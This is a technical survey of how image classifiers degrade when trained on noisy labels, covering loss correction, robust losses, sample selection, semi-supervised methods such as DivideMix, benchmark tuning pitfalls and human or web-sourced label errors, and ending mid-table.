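Accuracy at the end of training stays within three points of the prediction. The prediction is less accurate on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. At 20% stated noise, final accuracy was 62% instead of the predicted 80%, and at 50% noise it was 37% instead of 50%. The rule leaves out the mistakes that a network makes even after training on clean labels, and these are common on harder datasets.

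Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, showed that networks also repeat label errors on the same kinds of image that were mislabelled in training. They labelled CIFAR-10 images as either animals or objects, then changed the label of 30% of the cats to "object". A network that fitted every training label called about 30% of new cats objects and classified other animals largely as before, even though no label identified an animal as a cat. A classifier that copies the label of the most similar training image would behave the same way, and Nakkiran and Bansal proved a version of the result for it. The pattern disappeared when they stopped training early.

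More data does not remove this loss if the network keeps training until it fits every label. Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, trained networks to distinguish zeros from ones in photographs of house numbers. As they added data, the test error of fully trained networks settled at about one point for each point of label noise. When they stopped training at the best moment, the error approached zero.

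Overfitting is called tempered when the error neither disappears nor rises to the level of guessing. *From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) and *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (2024) prove that certain simple networks overfit this way. The guarantee that empirical risk minimization (ERM) finds a good classifier despite random label flips does not help here, because it requires many more training samples than the networks could fit with arbitrary labels.

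### Symmetric and asymmetric noise at the same fraction

According to the straight-line rule, a network that memorises its labels loses the same accuracy whether the errors in each class are spread over all the other classes (symmetric noise) or all go to one similar class (one-to-one swaps). At 40% noise on ten classes, accuracy on clean test labels would be 60% in both cases. If the test labels had the same noise, however, measured accuracy would be 38% for symmetric noise and 52% for one-to-one swaps (0.6² + 0.4²), because with swaps the prediction and the test label always match when both are wrong.

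In practice, asymmetric noise can do more damage than symmetric noise. Li and colleagues also trained their unprotected network on CIFAR-10 with 40% asymmetric noise. The usual version of this test changes labels in only five of the ten classes, so about 20% of all labels are wrong, close to the 18% in their mildest symmetric test.

| Noise | Labels actually wrong | Peak accuracy | Final accuracy |
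|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 18% | 86.8% | 82.7% |
| Asymmetric | About 20% | 85.0% | 72.3% |

The two peaks are close, but the final accuracies differ by ten points, and the asymmetric result is well below the 80% that the straight line predicts. Swaps between similar classes follow a pattern, which a network can learn without memorising each image. Li and colleagues observed that their network overfitted to asymmetric noise within the first ten epochs and became overconfident, which made wrong labels hard to recognise by their loss.

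Rolnick and colleagues tested milder forms of asymmetry on MNIST, with 20 noisy labels for each clean one. They gradually made one wrong class more common than the others. Accuracy stayed close to its level under symmetric noise until that class was almost as common as the true one, which is also the theoretical limit. Errors that favoured easily confused digits reduced accuracy slightly less than errors that favoured randomly chosen ones.

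### Newer and pretrained networks

Newer network designs still memorise wrong labels. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) tests ViT-S, a small vision transformer, and ConvNeXt-T, a modernised convolutional network. Its audit uses the trained network itself to estimate how many training labels are wrong and to list the suspect ones. At 60% symmetric noise, retraining with that list raised accuracy by 28 to 47 points, so ordinary training had lost at least that much.

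The audit's estimates also changed during training in a way that fits gradual memorisation. In one CIFAR-10 test, 58.4% of the labels were wrong. The estimate from ConvNeXt-T was 59.3% after two epochs but 50.0% after 40, presumably because labels the network had memorised no longer looked wrong. The estimate from ViT-S fell less, from 59.2% to 54.8%.

Pretraining can change the curve much more than a new design does. In linear probing, a network pretrained on other data stays fixed, and only a linear classifier on top of it learns from the noisy labels. The table shows accuracies without protection against wrong labels, calculated from the results and improvements reported in *LiLAW* (2025), which presents a method for weighting training samples. The tests used a version of CIFAR-100, apparently with linear probing.

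| Symmetric noise | Accuracy without protection |
|---|---|
| 0% | 80.9% |
| 20% | 78.1% |
| 40% | 75.9% |
| 60% | 71.8% |
| 70% | 68.2% |

At 70% noise, a network that had memorised its labels would score no more than about 30%. A linear probe does much better because the noisy labels cannot change the features it uses, and it has far fewer parameters for memorising them. Full fine-tuning removes that protection because it updates every parameter of the pretrained network, and *LiLAW* describes it as severely overfitting to noise.

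Linear probes can overfit too, especially when there are few samples per feature. *Spectral Overfitting in Noisy Linear Probing of Pretrained Representations* (2026) studies this problem with 5,000 training images and 2 to 1,280 feature dimensions.

The pretraining does not need labels. In *Pre-train to Gain* (2025), networks first trained on a dataset's images without labels, then on the same images with their noisy labels. They were more accurate on clean test data than networks without pretraining, and their advantage grew with the noise rate.

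## Training methods that help neural networks resist wrong labels

A network trained on wrong labels is often most accurate early in training, before it memorises them, so stopping then recovers much of the lost accuracy. More elaborate methods try to recover more, but each depends on an assumption about the errors, the network or the available data, and some do worse than standard training when that assumption is false.

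### Loss correction

*Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, 2016) proposed two ways of correcting the loss with a matrix of label-flip probabilities. Each row of the matrix gives the probabilities that an image of one true class receives each label.

| True class | Labelled "cat" | Labelled "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 70% | 30% |
| Dog | 10% | 90% |

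Forward correction converts the network's prediction of the true class into a prediction of the label, then applies cross-entropy to the result. For example, suppose 70% of cats and 10% of other images are labelled "cat". If the network gives an image a 90% chance of being a cat, the chance of the label "cat" is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 64%. For cat images, the corrected loss is lowest when the network is certain they are cats, because the predicted chance of the label "cat" is then 70%, which matches the data. Without the correction, the loss is lowest when the network gives them a 70% chance of being cats.

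The correction can work even when most labels in a class are wrong. If 60% of cats had the label "dog", standard training would train the network to classify cats as dogs. With the right matrix, the correction would convert a 100% prediction of "cat" into a 40% chance of the label "cat", which matches the data. With two classes, the labels carry no information about the true class only when both rows of the matrix are the same.

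Backward correction uses the inverse of the matrix to change the loss instead of the prediction. In the example, the corrected loss for an image labelled "cat" is 1.5 times the loss for "cat" minus 0.5 times the loss for "dog". For an image labelled "dog", it is 1.17 times the loss for "dog" minus 0.17 times the loss for "cat". When the corrected losses are averaged over the labels a true cat can receive, weighted by their probabilities, the "dog" terms cancel and exactly the loss for "cat" remains.

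Users rarely know the matrix, and a bad estimate can make accuracy lower than standard training would. Patrini and colleagues estimated it by training a network on the noisy labels and finding, for each class, an image that the network assigned to that class with high confidence. They assumed that the image truly belonged to the class and used the network's predicted probabilities for it as the class's row in the matrix. *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels* (Zhang and Sabuncu, 2018) tested the method on CIFAR-100 with 40% of each class's labels changed to the next class. Accuracy was 43% with standard training, 71% with the true matrix and 34% with the estimated one.

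A network can memorise wrong labels even when the loss is corrected with the true matrix of flip probabilities. Suppose a photograph of a cat is labelled "dog", and the corrected probability of that label is 30% if the network predicts "cat" and 90% if it predicts "dog". A network that can fit each image separately lowers its loss by predicting "dog". Zhang and Sabuncu note that, for such a network, the corrected and uncorrected losses have the same solution whenever the true class is the most likely label. The correction also assumes that every image in a class has the same flip probabilities, which is not true of instance-dependent noise.

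### Noise-tolerant losses

Some losses need no matrix because symmetric noise leaves their best solution unchanged. The condition is that a prediction's losses against all K possible labels add up to a constant, C. If L is the loss against the true label, the expected loss under symmetric noise is then

(1 − η)L + η(C − L)/(K − 1) = (1 − ηK/(K − 1))L + ηC/(K − 1).

The last term is the same for every prediction, so if η is below (K − 1)/K, minimising the noisy loss also minimises the clean loss. *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves that such losses tolerate noise. For asymmetric noise, the guarantee also requires that some network could reach zero loss on clean data.

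The mean absolute error, 1 − p for a label with predicted probability p, meets the condition because the probabilities of the K classes add up to 1, so the losses always add up to K − 1. Cross-entropy does not meet it, because the sum of its losses depends on the prediction. With ten classes, the losses add up to 23 if each class is given a probability of 10%, but to about 42 if one class is given 91% and each of the others 1%. Random wrong labels therefore penalise confident predictions, as they do with the logistic loss.

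The drawback is that the network fits the data more slowly. The table shows how strongly one sample's gradient raises the score that the network gives that sample's label before it converts scores into probabilities.

| Probability of the label | Cross-entropy | Generalised cross-entropy (q = 0.7) | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
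| 90% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

When a network is trained with mean absolute error as the loss, a label to which it assigns a low probability has almost no effect. This protects against wrong labels but slows early learning, because an untrained network assigns every label a low probability. With 100 classes, each label's probability starts at about 1%, so the first gradients are about 100 times weaker than with cross-entropy. On clean CIFAR-100 labels, Zhang and Sabuncu reached 39.9% accuracy after seven epochs with cross-entropy, but never more than 38.3% in 2,000 epochs with mean absolute error.

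They proposed generalised cross-entropy as a compromise:

loss = (1 − p^q)/q, with q between 0 and 1.

As q approaches 0, this loss becomes cross-entropy, and at q = 1 it is the mean absolute error. With ten classes and q = 0.7, the losses against all the labels add up to a nearly constant sum, between 11.4 and 12.9. Noisier data needed a larger q to prevent overfitting, but on clean data a larger q slowed training and lowered accuracy. A truncated version makes the loss constant when p is below one half, so those samples stop influencing training until the network gives their labels a higher probability.

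Later losses are meant to tolerate wrong labels without the slow fitting. *Joint Asymmetric Loss for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2025) describes several, including sums of two noise-tolerant losses and "asymmetric" losses, which replace the constant-sum condition with the requirement that correct labels outnumber wrong ones.

### Sample selection

Since networks usually learn correct labels first, a high loss early in training suggests that a label is wrong. *Co-teaching* (2018) introduces a method that trains two networks at once. In each batch, each network picks the samples on which its loss is lowest, and the other network trains on them. The networks exchange samples because a network that chose its own could keep reinforcing its early mistakes, and two networks with different starting points make partly different mistakes.

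Easy samples tend to have low loss, as correctly labelled ones do, so selecting samples by low loss tends to discard images that are correctly labelled but hard. Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) add in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* that the selected samples produce small gradients, which slows learning, and may be too similar to one another to teach the network about the rest of the data.

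Another approach tests each label with a network that never trained on it. Chen and colleagues split the data in half, trained on one half, and kept the samples in the other half whose labels matched the network's predictions. They then passed these samples to a version of co-teaching. Their quadratic law gives the expected share of correct labels in such a selection. With ten classes and 40% symmetric noise, 36% of samples match on the true class and about 2% on the same wrong class. The selection is therefore 95% correct, though it omits 40% of the correctly labelled samples. With one-to-one swaps at the same rate, 16% match on the same wrong class, so only 69% of the selection is correct.

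Selecting samples by loss works badly once a network has memorised its labels, because wrong labels then have a low loss too. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* uses the pattern of the gradient instead of its size. For cross-entropy, each sample's gradient is 1 − p times a pattern that shows which parameters the sample would change, where p is the probability the network gives to the sample's label. Memorising a label brings 1 − p close to zero, but dividing the gradient by its size recovers the pattern. The method computes this pattern under the given label and under the most similar other class, and flags the sample if the other class fits better.

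The usual measure of such a score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen wrong label as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one. Across 22 tests on trained networks, the audit averaged 0.95, compared with 0.73 to 0.89 for the loss and other scores that use only the final network. Retraining without the flagged samples raised accuracy in every test, by 11.5 points on average. The audit was weaker on errors between similar classes. In a test with 1,000 classes, it found 97% of labels changed to a random species but only 49% of those changed to a related one.

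### Semi-supervised learning

A wrong label does not make its image useless. DivideMix, which Li and colleagues introduced, discards the suspect labels but keeps training on the images, as follows:

1. Two networks train on all the labels for ten epochs on CIFAR-10, or 30 on CIFAR-100.
2. For each network, the method fits two bell curves to the losses of all the samples. A sample's probability of being clean, w, is the probability that its loss belongs to the lower curve.
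3. Samples with w above a threshold, usually 0.5, keep their labels. The rest become unlabelled images. Each network trains on the division that the other one produced.
4. A labelled sample's target is w times its label plus 1 − w times the network's prediction. With a label of "cat", a w of 0.8 and a prediction of 60% cat, the target is 92% cat.
5. An unlabelled image's target is the average prediction of both networks for slightly altered copies of it.
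6. The method sharpens the targets. Predictions of 60%, 30% and 10%, for example, become 78%, 20% and 2%.
7. Finally, it blends random pairs of images and their targets, a technique called mixup, and trains on the blends.

Steps 2 to 7 repeat every epoch, and the final classifier averages the two networks. Under asymmetric noise, early overconfidence makes the two curves hard to tell apart, so Li and colleagues also penalised confident predictions during the first ten epochs.

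The method fails when the networks' guesses are mostly wrong, because those guesses become the training targets. Keeping two networks reduced this risk. With only one, final accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 90% noise fell from 75.4% to 73.2%. Blending labels with predictions in step 4 mattered most for asymmetric noise, where omitting it lowered final accuracy from 92.1% to 86.3%. At 20% symmetric noise, omitting it lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points.

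### Early-learning regularisation

Liu and colleagues kept every sample and label, and added a term to the loss that holds the network near its earlier predictions. For each sample, the method keeps a running average of the network's past predictions, t. The loss is

cross-entropy + λ ln(1 − p·t),

where p is the list of current class probabilities, p·t measures its agreement with t, and λ sets the strength of the term. The logarithm falls as the agreement grows, so the network gains by staying consistent.

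Suppose a photograph of a cat is labelled "dog", and the network's current prediction and its average past prediction are both 90% cat. Cross-entropy pushes the score for "cat" down with a strength of 0.9, while the extra term pushes it up with a strength of 0.4λ. At λ = 2.25, the two cancel and the wrong label has no effect. If the label were "cat", cross-entropy would push the score up with a strength of only 0.1, and the extra term would add 0.9. The extra term therefore keeps correctly labelled samples influencing training after the network has learned them. Without it, wrong labels would supply most of the gradient at that stage.

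The term preserves early predictions whether they are right or wrong, so it cannot correct the network on a class it got wrong from the start. A stronger version, ELR+, adds mixup, a second network and an average of the network's parameters over training. On CIFAR-10, these additions together raised accuracy from 72.5% to 88.6% at 80% noise and from 90.8% to 93.7% at 40% noise.

### Using a small trusted set

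A few labels known to be correct make it much easier to estimate how the others flip. *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2018) proposed Gold Loss Correction, which first trains a network on the untrusted labels. It then runs this network on the trusted images of each class and averages the predicted probabilities. If the average for trusted cats is 70% "cat" and 30% "dog", those numbers form the "cat" row of the flip matrix. A new network then trains with forward correction on the untrusted data and ordinary cross-entropy on the trusted data.

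Hendrycks and colleagues tested corruption from 0 to 100% in steps of ten points. The table shows the average error on CIFAR-10 over that range (more exactly, the area under the error curve), with 5% of the training data trusted. In the one-to-one flips, each class's corrupted labels all moved to one other class.

| Method | Random labels | One-to-one flips |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training on all data | 31.9% | 53.3% |
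| Training on trusted data only | 39.6% | 39.6% |
| Forward correction, no trusted data | 9.1% | 38.6% |
| Gold Loss Correction | 9.0% | 6.6% |

Training on the trusted data alone ignores the other labels, so its error is the same in both columns. Hendrycks and colleagues also tested distillation, which blends the untrusted labels with the predictions of a network trained on the trusted data. Distillation had an error of 29.7% in both cases.

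Trusted labels matter most for one-to-one flips. Once more than half of the cats are labelled "dog", it is impossible to tell which class is which from the noisy labels alone, but a few cats with trusted labels are enough. For random labels, forward correction did almost as well without trusted data. But in Li and colleagues' experiments it barely improved on standard training, perhaps because their network memorised more.

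The estimate needs enough trusted images per class and a network that predicts the noisy labels well. It also assumes label flips depend only on the class. The advantage shrinks when the errors have no strong pattern. Hendrycks and colleagues drew labels from a weak classifier's predictions, so only 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels were correct. With 1% trusted data, the method's error was 26.9%, compared with 28.3% for standard training.

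*Robust Self-Training with Closed-loop Label Correction for Learning from Noisy Labels* (Lin, Liu and Zhou, 2026) replaces the matrix with a small network that corrects each label using the image's features, so the correction can vary within a class. The main CIFAR tests use 5,000 trusted images. To avoid depending on one bad correction, the method combines the original label with all the corrections so far, weighted by how well each works on held-out trusted images.

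### Accuracy at matched noise levels

The table below gives results from 2020 for an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10. The first number in each cell is the peak test accuracy, and the second is the average over the last ten epochs. For ELR+, the second number instead comes from Liu and colleagues' separate evaluation on held-out data. Under symmetric noise, replacement labels are drawn at random from all ten classes, including the true one, so 90% noise makes 81% of labels wrong.

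| Method | 20% symmetric | 50% symmetric | 80% symmetric | 90% symmetric | 40% asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 86.8 / 82.7 | 79.4 / 57.9 | 62.9 / 26.1 | 42.7 / 16.8 | 85.0 / 72.3 |
| Forward correction | 86.8 / 83.1 | 79.8 / 59.4 | 63.3 / 26.2 | 42.9 / 18.8 | 87.2 / 83.1 |
| Co-teaching+ | 89.5 / 88.2 | 85.7 / 84.1 | 67.4 / 45.5 | 47.9 / 30.1 | – |
| Mixup alone | 95.6 / 92.3 | 87.1 / 77.6 | 71.6 / 46.7 | 52.2 / 43.9 | – |
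| DivideMix | 96.1 / 95.7 | 94.6 / 94.4 | 93.2 / 92.9 | 76.0 / 75.4 | 93.4 / 92.1 |
| ELR+ | 95.8 / 94.6 | 94.8 / 93.8 | 93.3 / 91.1 | 78.7 / 75.2 | 93.0 / 92.7 |

Co-teaching+, a later version of co-teaching, trains on samples where the two networks disagree. Gold Loss Correction has no entry because Hendrycks and colleagues used a different network and reported averages over many noise levels.

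A separate table compares earlier results for noise-tolerant losses on a 34-layer network. Zhang and Sabuncu measured all the rows except the last, which comes from Liu and colleagues.

| Loss | 20% symmetric | 40% symmetric | 60% symmetric | 80% symmetric | 40% asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 87.0 | 81.9 | 74.1 | 53.8 | 80.1 |
| Mean absolute error | 83.7 | 67.0 | 64.2 | 38.6 | 45.5 |
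| Generalised cross-entropy | 89.8 | 87.1 | 82.5 | 64.1 | 76.7 |
| Truncated version | 89.7 | 87.6 | 82.7 | 67.9 | 82.3 |
| Forward correction, true matrix | 88.6 | 85.1 | 79.1 | 64.3 | 88.1 |
| Early-learning regularisation | 91.2 | 89.2 | 86.1 | 73.9 | 90.1 |

Mean absolute error did worse than cross-entropy at every noise level. Its guarantee applies only to the best solution, which training did not find. Generalised cross-entropy helped against symmetric noise but not against 40% asymmetric noise. Zhang and Sabuncu suggest that the networks became confident in wrong labels when the classes were very similar, which removes the signal the loss relies on.

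### Why the curves separate at high noise

The peak accuracies in the 18-layer comparison span 9 points at 20% noise and 30 points at 80%. Part of the reason is that standard training loses less accuracy at low noise. A network that memorises all its training labels ends up with an accuracy close to the share of correct labels, so a perfect remedy could gain at most about 18 points at 20% noise and 72 points at 80%.

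Ordinary improvements to training also account for much of the gain at low noise. Mixup alone, which does not look for wrong labels, came within half a percentage point of DivideMix's peak accuracy at 20% noise but was 22 points behind at 80% noise.

The rest of the difference between methods comes from how much of the data they can use. At 80% noise, about 14,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training labels are correct. If a method finds most of them and keeps the other 36,000 images as unlabelled data, its task is nearly the same as ordinary semi-supervised learning, where a few thousand labels can be enough. Methods that only reduce the influence of wrong labels learn much less from those images.

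Even the best methods depend on reasonable early predictions, so their accuracy also eventually falls as noise increases. Standard training peaks at 43% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 90% noise, which gives DivideMix poor guesses to start from. On CIFAR-100, DivideMix's peak accuracy drops from 77.3% at 20% noise to 31.5% at 90% noise, where about 55 labels per class are correct.

### What the methods cost on clean data

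These comparisons start at 20% noise, so they omit the lower noise levels, where a robust method is most likely to reduce accuracy. Mean absolute error clearly lowers accuracy on clean data, and generalised cross-entropy does so to a lesser degree as q grows. Forward correction with the right matrix should not lower accuracy on clean data, because that matrix leaves predictions unchanged. But with an estimated matrix, it reached only 46% on CIFAR-100 at 10% asymmetric noise, against 67% for standard training.

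Sample selection discards some correct labels. If a user sets the method to discard 20% of a clean CIFAR-10 training set, it loses 10,000 correct labels, probably from the hardest images. Detectors that set this percentage automatically can lose fewer. For example, the audit in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* flagged at most 1% of clean training labels. Semi-supervised methods keep the images whose labels they discard, but need more computation. DivideMix took 5.2 hours to train on CIFAR-10, compared with 4.3 for Co-teaching+.

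### Results from 2025 and 2026

*Holistic Reliability Propagation* (Mao, Peng and Gu, 2026) gives each training sample two weights, one for its label and one for the network's own prediction. Both weights can be low if neither the label nor the prediction seems reliable. To set the weights, the method takes a trial training step and checks whether more weight on either source would lower the loss on 1,000 clean images. The table shows the paper's CIFAR-10 comparison.

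| Method | 20% symmetric | 50% symmetric | 80% symmetric | 90% symmetric | 40% asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 89.1 | 79.0 | 61.9 | 48.5 | 82.1 |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 92.3 | 88.6 | 71.4 | 50.6 | 75.4 |
| DivideMix | 93.0 | 94.9 | 93.1 | 66.4 | 83.8 |
| UNICON | 94.0 | 95.6 | 93.9 | 89.4 | 94.1 |
| ProMix | 95.5 | 94.1 | 89.9 | 76.6 | 94.5 |
| PSSCL | 96.0 | 95.6 | 95.2 | 62.8 | 83.4 |
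| Holistic Reliability Propagation | 96.4 | 96.0 | 94.4 | 88.2 | 95.7 |

UNICON selects samples evenly across classes, because selecting them by low loss alone would favour the easy classes. It also trains the network to give similar images similar features. UNICON has the highest accuracy at 90% noise. Mao and colleagues explain that at this noise level their own method reduces nearly all the weights to their minimum, so learning stalls.

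Mao and colleagues describe symmetric noise as changing labels to other classes. Changing 90% of the labels this way would leave them with no information, so for the results in the 90% column, a randomly assigned label could presumably also be the true one.

Small differences in this table are weak evidence that one method is better than another. DivideMix scores 66.4% at 90% noise and 83.8% under asymmetric noise here, but 76.0% and 93.4% in its original paper. Both scores differ by 9.6 points, which is more than many of the gaps between methods.

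Other recent results at low noise are similar. *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* (2026) extends an existing method, RoLR, with a new way to judge how reliable labels and predictions are. With 20% instance-dependent noise, accuracy rose from 95.4% to 95.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 79.1% to 80.3% on CIFAR-100.

Methods that change only the loss are still further behind other methods at high noise. *Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives for Noisy Labels* (2025) reports 83.2% final accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 60% symmetric noise, 2.8 points above the best competing loss. DivideMix reached 94.3% at that noise level in 2020, though it used two networks and altered images much more heavily.

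### How tuning can flatter a method

Peak accuracy can be identified only with clean test labels, and it overstates the performance of methods that later overfit. At 80% noise, Co-teaching+ peaks at 67.4% but ends at 45.5%. At 90% noise, Liu and colleagues reported a peak of 78.7% for ELR+, but 75.2% with held-out evaluation. ELR+ therefore appears better than DivideMix, which peaks at 76.0%, by the first figure and worse by the second.

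Tuning settings separately for each noise level gives methods a similar advantage. Li and colleagues used a small validation set to choose the weight of DivideMix's unlabelled loss, which ranged from 0 at 20% noise to 50 at 90% noise on CIFAR-10. *ε-Softmax* (2025) lists generalised cross-entropy's parameter q as 0.5 for clean CIFAR-100 labels and 0.9 at 80% noise. A user who doesn't know the noise level cannot copy these choices. A degradation curve made from them shows accuracy under the setting chosen for each noise level, not how any one setting performs as noise grows.

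*Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) notes that many CIFAR-10 experiments used 10,000 clean samples for tuning, and argues that noisy validation labels are enough. Symmetric noise preserves the ranking of classifiers on average, but at 80% stated noise on ten classes, a one-point gap in true accuracy shrinks to 0.2 points. With 5,000 validation images, chance typically moves each measured accuracy by about 0.6 points.

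Noise in the validation labels can reverse the ranking of two methods. *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* (2021) compares a classifier trained by co-teaching with one pretrained without labels. The co-teaching classifier scored lower on noisy validation labels (45.9% versus 46.5%) but higher on clean ones (69.9% versus 65.8%).

A method could also train on the clean validation labels. In experiments by Hendrycks and colleagues, using 2,500 trusted CIFAR-10 labels cut the average error under one-to-one flips from 53.3% to 6.6%. A method tuned on several thousand clean labels should therefore be compared with methods that are allowed to train on those labels, as well as with standard training on noisy ones.

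Few comparisons tune every method equally. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) finds that earlier studies of wrong-label detectors usually tested a new method against one or two others, with unequal tuning. For training methods, *AlleNoise* (2024) comes closer to a fair test. It reimplements eight published methods in one software framework and tunes each on the same text dataset. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) accounts for the choice of stopping point by reporting three accuracies for each method: the peak, the average over the last few epochs, and the accuracy at the epoch selected using noisy validation labels. Neither *AlleNoise* nor the medical benchmark repeats the CIFAR-10 comparisons above, so the exact order of the leading methods on CIFAR-10 remains uncertain.

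## Label errors made by people, web searches and language models

Most of the training curves so far come from label errors that researchers added at random or by a fixed rule. Real errors are usually instance-dependent, meaning they are more likely on some examples, such as blurry photographs or items from overlapping categories. A model can learn these errors as if they were part of the task, which can make them more or less harmful than random flips at the same rate, depending on the dataset.

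### Counting errors in benchmark test sets

Checking every label in a large dataset by hand is expensive. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used classifiers to pick out suspicious labels in ten widely used benchmarks and paid people to check only those. Their method, confident learning, works as follows:

1. A classifier predicts class probabilities for each sample without having trained on that sample.
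2. For each class, the method averages the predicted probability of that class over all samples with that label. This average is the class's threshold, so classes that the classifier finds difficult get a lower one.
3. If a sample labelled "cat" has a probability of "dog" above the dog threshold, it counts as a likely dog. Adding up these cases over all pairs of classes gives an estimate of how many labels are wrong.
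4. The method flags that many samples, starting with those whose label looks least likely compared with the best alternative.

Five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then reviewed each flagged sample and chose the given label, the classifier's suggestion, both or neither. The given label counted as wrong unless at least three workers chose only that label.

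| Dataset | Contents | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs, 10 classes | 0.54% |
| 20news | Newsgroup posts | 1.09% |
| AudioSet | Sound clips | 1.35% |
| Caltech-256 | Photographs, 256 classes | 1.54% |
| IMDB | Film reviews | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | Product reviews | 3.90% |
| ImageNet | Photographs, 1,000 classes | 5.83% |
| CIFAR-100 | Small photographs, 100 classes | 5.85% |
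| QuickDraw | Sketches by players of an online game | 10.12% |

The average is 3.3%. For QuickDraw and Amazon Reviews, which have millions of samples, the workers checked only a random selection of the flagged labels.

These figures are lower limits, because only the labels flagged by the method were checked. For ImageNet, experts later reviewed 1,000 unflagged images and judged 16% of them mislabelled. Unflagged images make up 89% of the test set, so Northcutt and colleagues put the true error rate closer to 20% than to 6%. That estimate depends heavily on what counts as an error. In more than half of the unflagged errors, the label was correct but a second label fitted equally well. Only 3% of the unflagged images had a single, clearly better label.

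### Labels from crowd workers and online shops

CIFAR-10 has few errors partly because its makers searched the web for pictures of each class and had students reject those that did not fit. For *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021), Wei, Zhu and colleagues had 747 Mechanical Turk workers label the 50,000 training images from scratch, with three workers labelling each image. Workers earned three cents for every ten images, plus a bonus for labelling many. To identify errors, the researchers treated the original labels as correct.

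| Label set | Wrong labels |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one worker | 17–18% |
| CIFAR-10, majority of three | 9.0% |
| CIFAR-10, "worst" | 40.2% |
| CIFAR-100, one worker | 40.2% |

The "worst" set uses a wrong label for every image that received at least one, so it is a stress test with a higher error rate than ordinary labelling would produce. The CIFAR-100 workers had to choose among 100 classes, and a quarter of their answers were outside the correct broad group.

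Majority voting among the three workers left 9% of the labels wrong. If their errors had been independent and spread evenly over the wrong classes, about 6% would have been wrong, so the workers evidently tended to make the same mistakes on the same images.

Web-collected datasets can be at least as noisy as the work of a single crowd worker. To build Clothing1M, Xiao, Xia and colleagues (*Learning from Massive Noisy Labeled Data for Image Classification*, 2015) gathered more than a million product photographs from shopping sites. They assigned each photograph to one of 14 classes using keywords in the seller's description, and corrected 72,409 labels by hand. Wei and colleagues list estimated error rates of 38% for Clothing1M and 20% for Food-101N, a similar collection of food photographs.

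Some label errors in Clothing1M are unrelated to the picture, for example because the text describes something else. Others arise between similar garments, because sellers differ in what they call a hoodie, a windbreaker or a jacket. Xiao and colleagues trained a network to estimate, from the image alone, the chance that its label is right. The network gave 91% and 82% for two clear photographs of T-shirts, but 24% and 31% for two that resembled chiffon tops.

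### Why clustered errors are harder to withstand

Suppose 200 of 1,000 cat photographs are labeled "dog". If the errors are random, about 80% of the labels are right for every kind of cat photograph, and a network that learns the most common label classifies all of them correctly. But if 250 of the photographs are dark and all 200 errors are among them, 80% of the dark photographs have the wrong label, and the network learns to classify dark cats as dogs. It can learn this early in training because the errors follow a consistent pattern, so early stopping helps less and a low loss is no longer evidence that a label is right.

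The crowd workers' errors varied with the class and appearance of the image. Workers swapped the labels on about a fifth of the snake and worm images in CIFAR-100, and for pine trees, shrews and streetcars the most common label was wrong. Wei and colleagues divided the images of each CIFAR-10 class into five groups by appearance, and the chance of each kind of mistake differed between the groups far more than random variation could explain.

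To measure how much this matters, they simulated errors with the same flip probabilities between each pair of classes, but on randomly chosen images. Any difference in accuracy then comes from which images have the wrong labels. The table shows test accuracy with the "worst" CIFAR-10 labels.

| Method | Workers' errors | Simulated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 77.7% | 86.7% |
| Forward correction | 79.8% | 86.9% |
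| Co-teaching+ | 83.3% | 85.9% |
| DivideMix | 92.6% | 92.9% |

Human errors did more harm here than simulated ones, lowering the accuracy of standard training by nine points more. Forward correction, which assumes that every example in a class has the same flip probabilities, also did much worse with human errors. DivideMix lost almost no accuracy, and early-learning regularisation did 1.6 points better with the workers' errors than with simulated ones.

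On CIFAR-100, the gap for standard training was only 1.2 points, and several methods did slightly better with the workers' errors, possibly because some of these "errors" are not really wrong. For example, a photograph of a man holding a flatfish has the official label "flatfish", but workers often chose "man".

### Web errors at controlled levels

The share of wrong labels in a web-collected dataset is usually fixed and unknown, so researchers cannot use the dataset to measure how accuracy falls as that share grows. In *Beyond Synthetic Noise*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2019) built datasets in which they could vary the share. They started with two clean photograph collections, Mini-ImageNet (100 classes) and Stanford Cars (196 car models).

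They searched Google Images using both the class names and the training images as queries. Three to five annotators then judged whether each result matched its class. From about 800,000 judgements on 212,588 images, they identified some 67,000 images with wrong labels.

Jiang and colleagues replaced a share of each class's training images with wrong images found for that class. The "ladybug" class, for example, gained pictures of flies. They did this at ten levels from 0 to 80% and made a second version of each dataset with symmetric label noise at the same levels. The test images stayed clean.

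The table shows the accuracy of a large convolutional network trained from scratch by the standard method. Each cell gives the peak accuracy, followed by the accuracy at the end of training.

| Wrong labels | Mini-ImageNet, simulated | Mini-ImageNet, web | Stanford Cars, simulated | Stanford Cars, web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
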